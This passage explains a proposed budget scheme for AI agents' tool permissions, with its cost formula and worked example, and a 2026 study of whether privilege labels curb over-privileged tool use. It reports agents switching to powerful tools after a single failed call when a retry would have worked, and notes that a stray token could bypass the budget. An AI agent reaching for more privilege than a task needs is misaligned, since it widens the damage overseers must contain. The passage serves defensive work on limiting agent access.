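Parkinson and colleagues cite this study in support of elastic least privilege, which would make the agent pay for power. The agent keeps a small baseline of permissions at no cost. It can lease more within an envelope that its owner sets, and a ceiling forbids dangerous combinations outright. Leases draw on a budget that refills over time. The cost per minute is

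ρ = s × Σ h·w

Here w is the power of each leased permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent keeps asking. The multiplier s is 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the session already has.

One such combination is untrusted input, sensitive data and a channel for sending data out or changing things. Suppose an agent that has read public comments has to repair a public code repository. It already has the first property, untrusted input, so s is 1.5 and reading the code uses 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write adds a second property and raises s to 3, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. The system always refuses a permission that would add the third property. In the paper's example, an agent that reads first and leases write access only when needed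 uses 93 units, compared with 240 for holding both permissions for 20 minutes.

The budget limits the extra power an agent can hold, whatever the model does. With 600 units to start and 5 more each minute, the limit over an hour is 600 + 5 × 60 = 900 unit-minutes, equivalent to five write permissions for the full hour. This holds only if every permission comes from the system that keeps the budget. A forgotten token in a file would bypass it. The budget also limits exposure rather than damage, since a deletion takes seconds. The proposal includes a simulation with chosen values but no trial.

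In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) later tested one part of it, whether agents choose better when they can see how much privilege each tool has. They ran the 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "write, cost 3/10". Every ordinary tool failed on its first call and worked on its second. The labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, about half. Labels giving an irrelevant response time did not have this effect, so the reduction came from the information about privilege.

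On most models, however, the labels alone mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. The agents tried each ordinary tool once and then switched to a powerful one, although retrying an ordinary tool would have worked. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege helped more. With both the labels and the instruction, the best result was 51.1% of scenarios completed without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. In the rest, the agent used one or didn't finish. The experiment didn't enforce any limits, so the effect of a real budget is unknown. The shop's patching agent has no stronger tool to use when a restart times out, which protects the servers more reliably than a label would.
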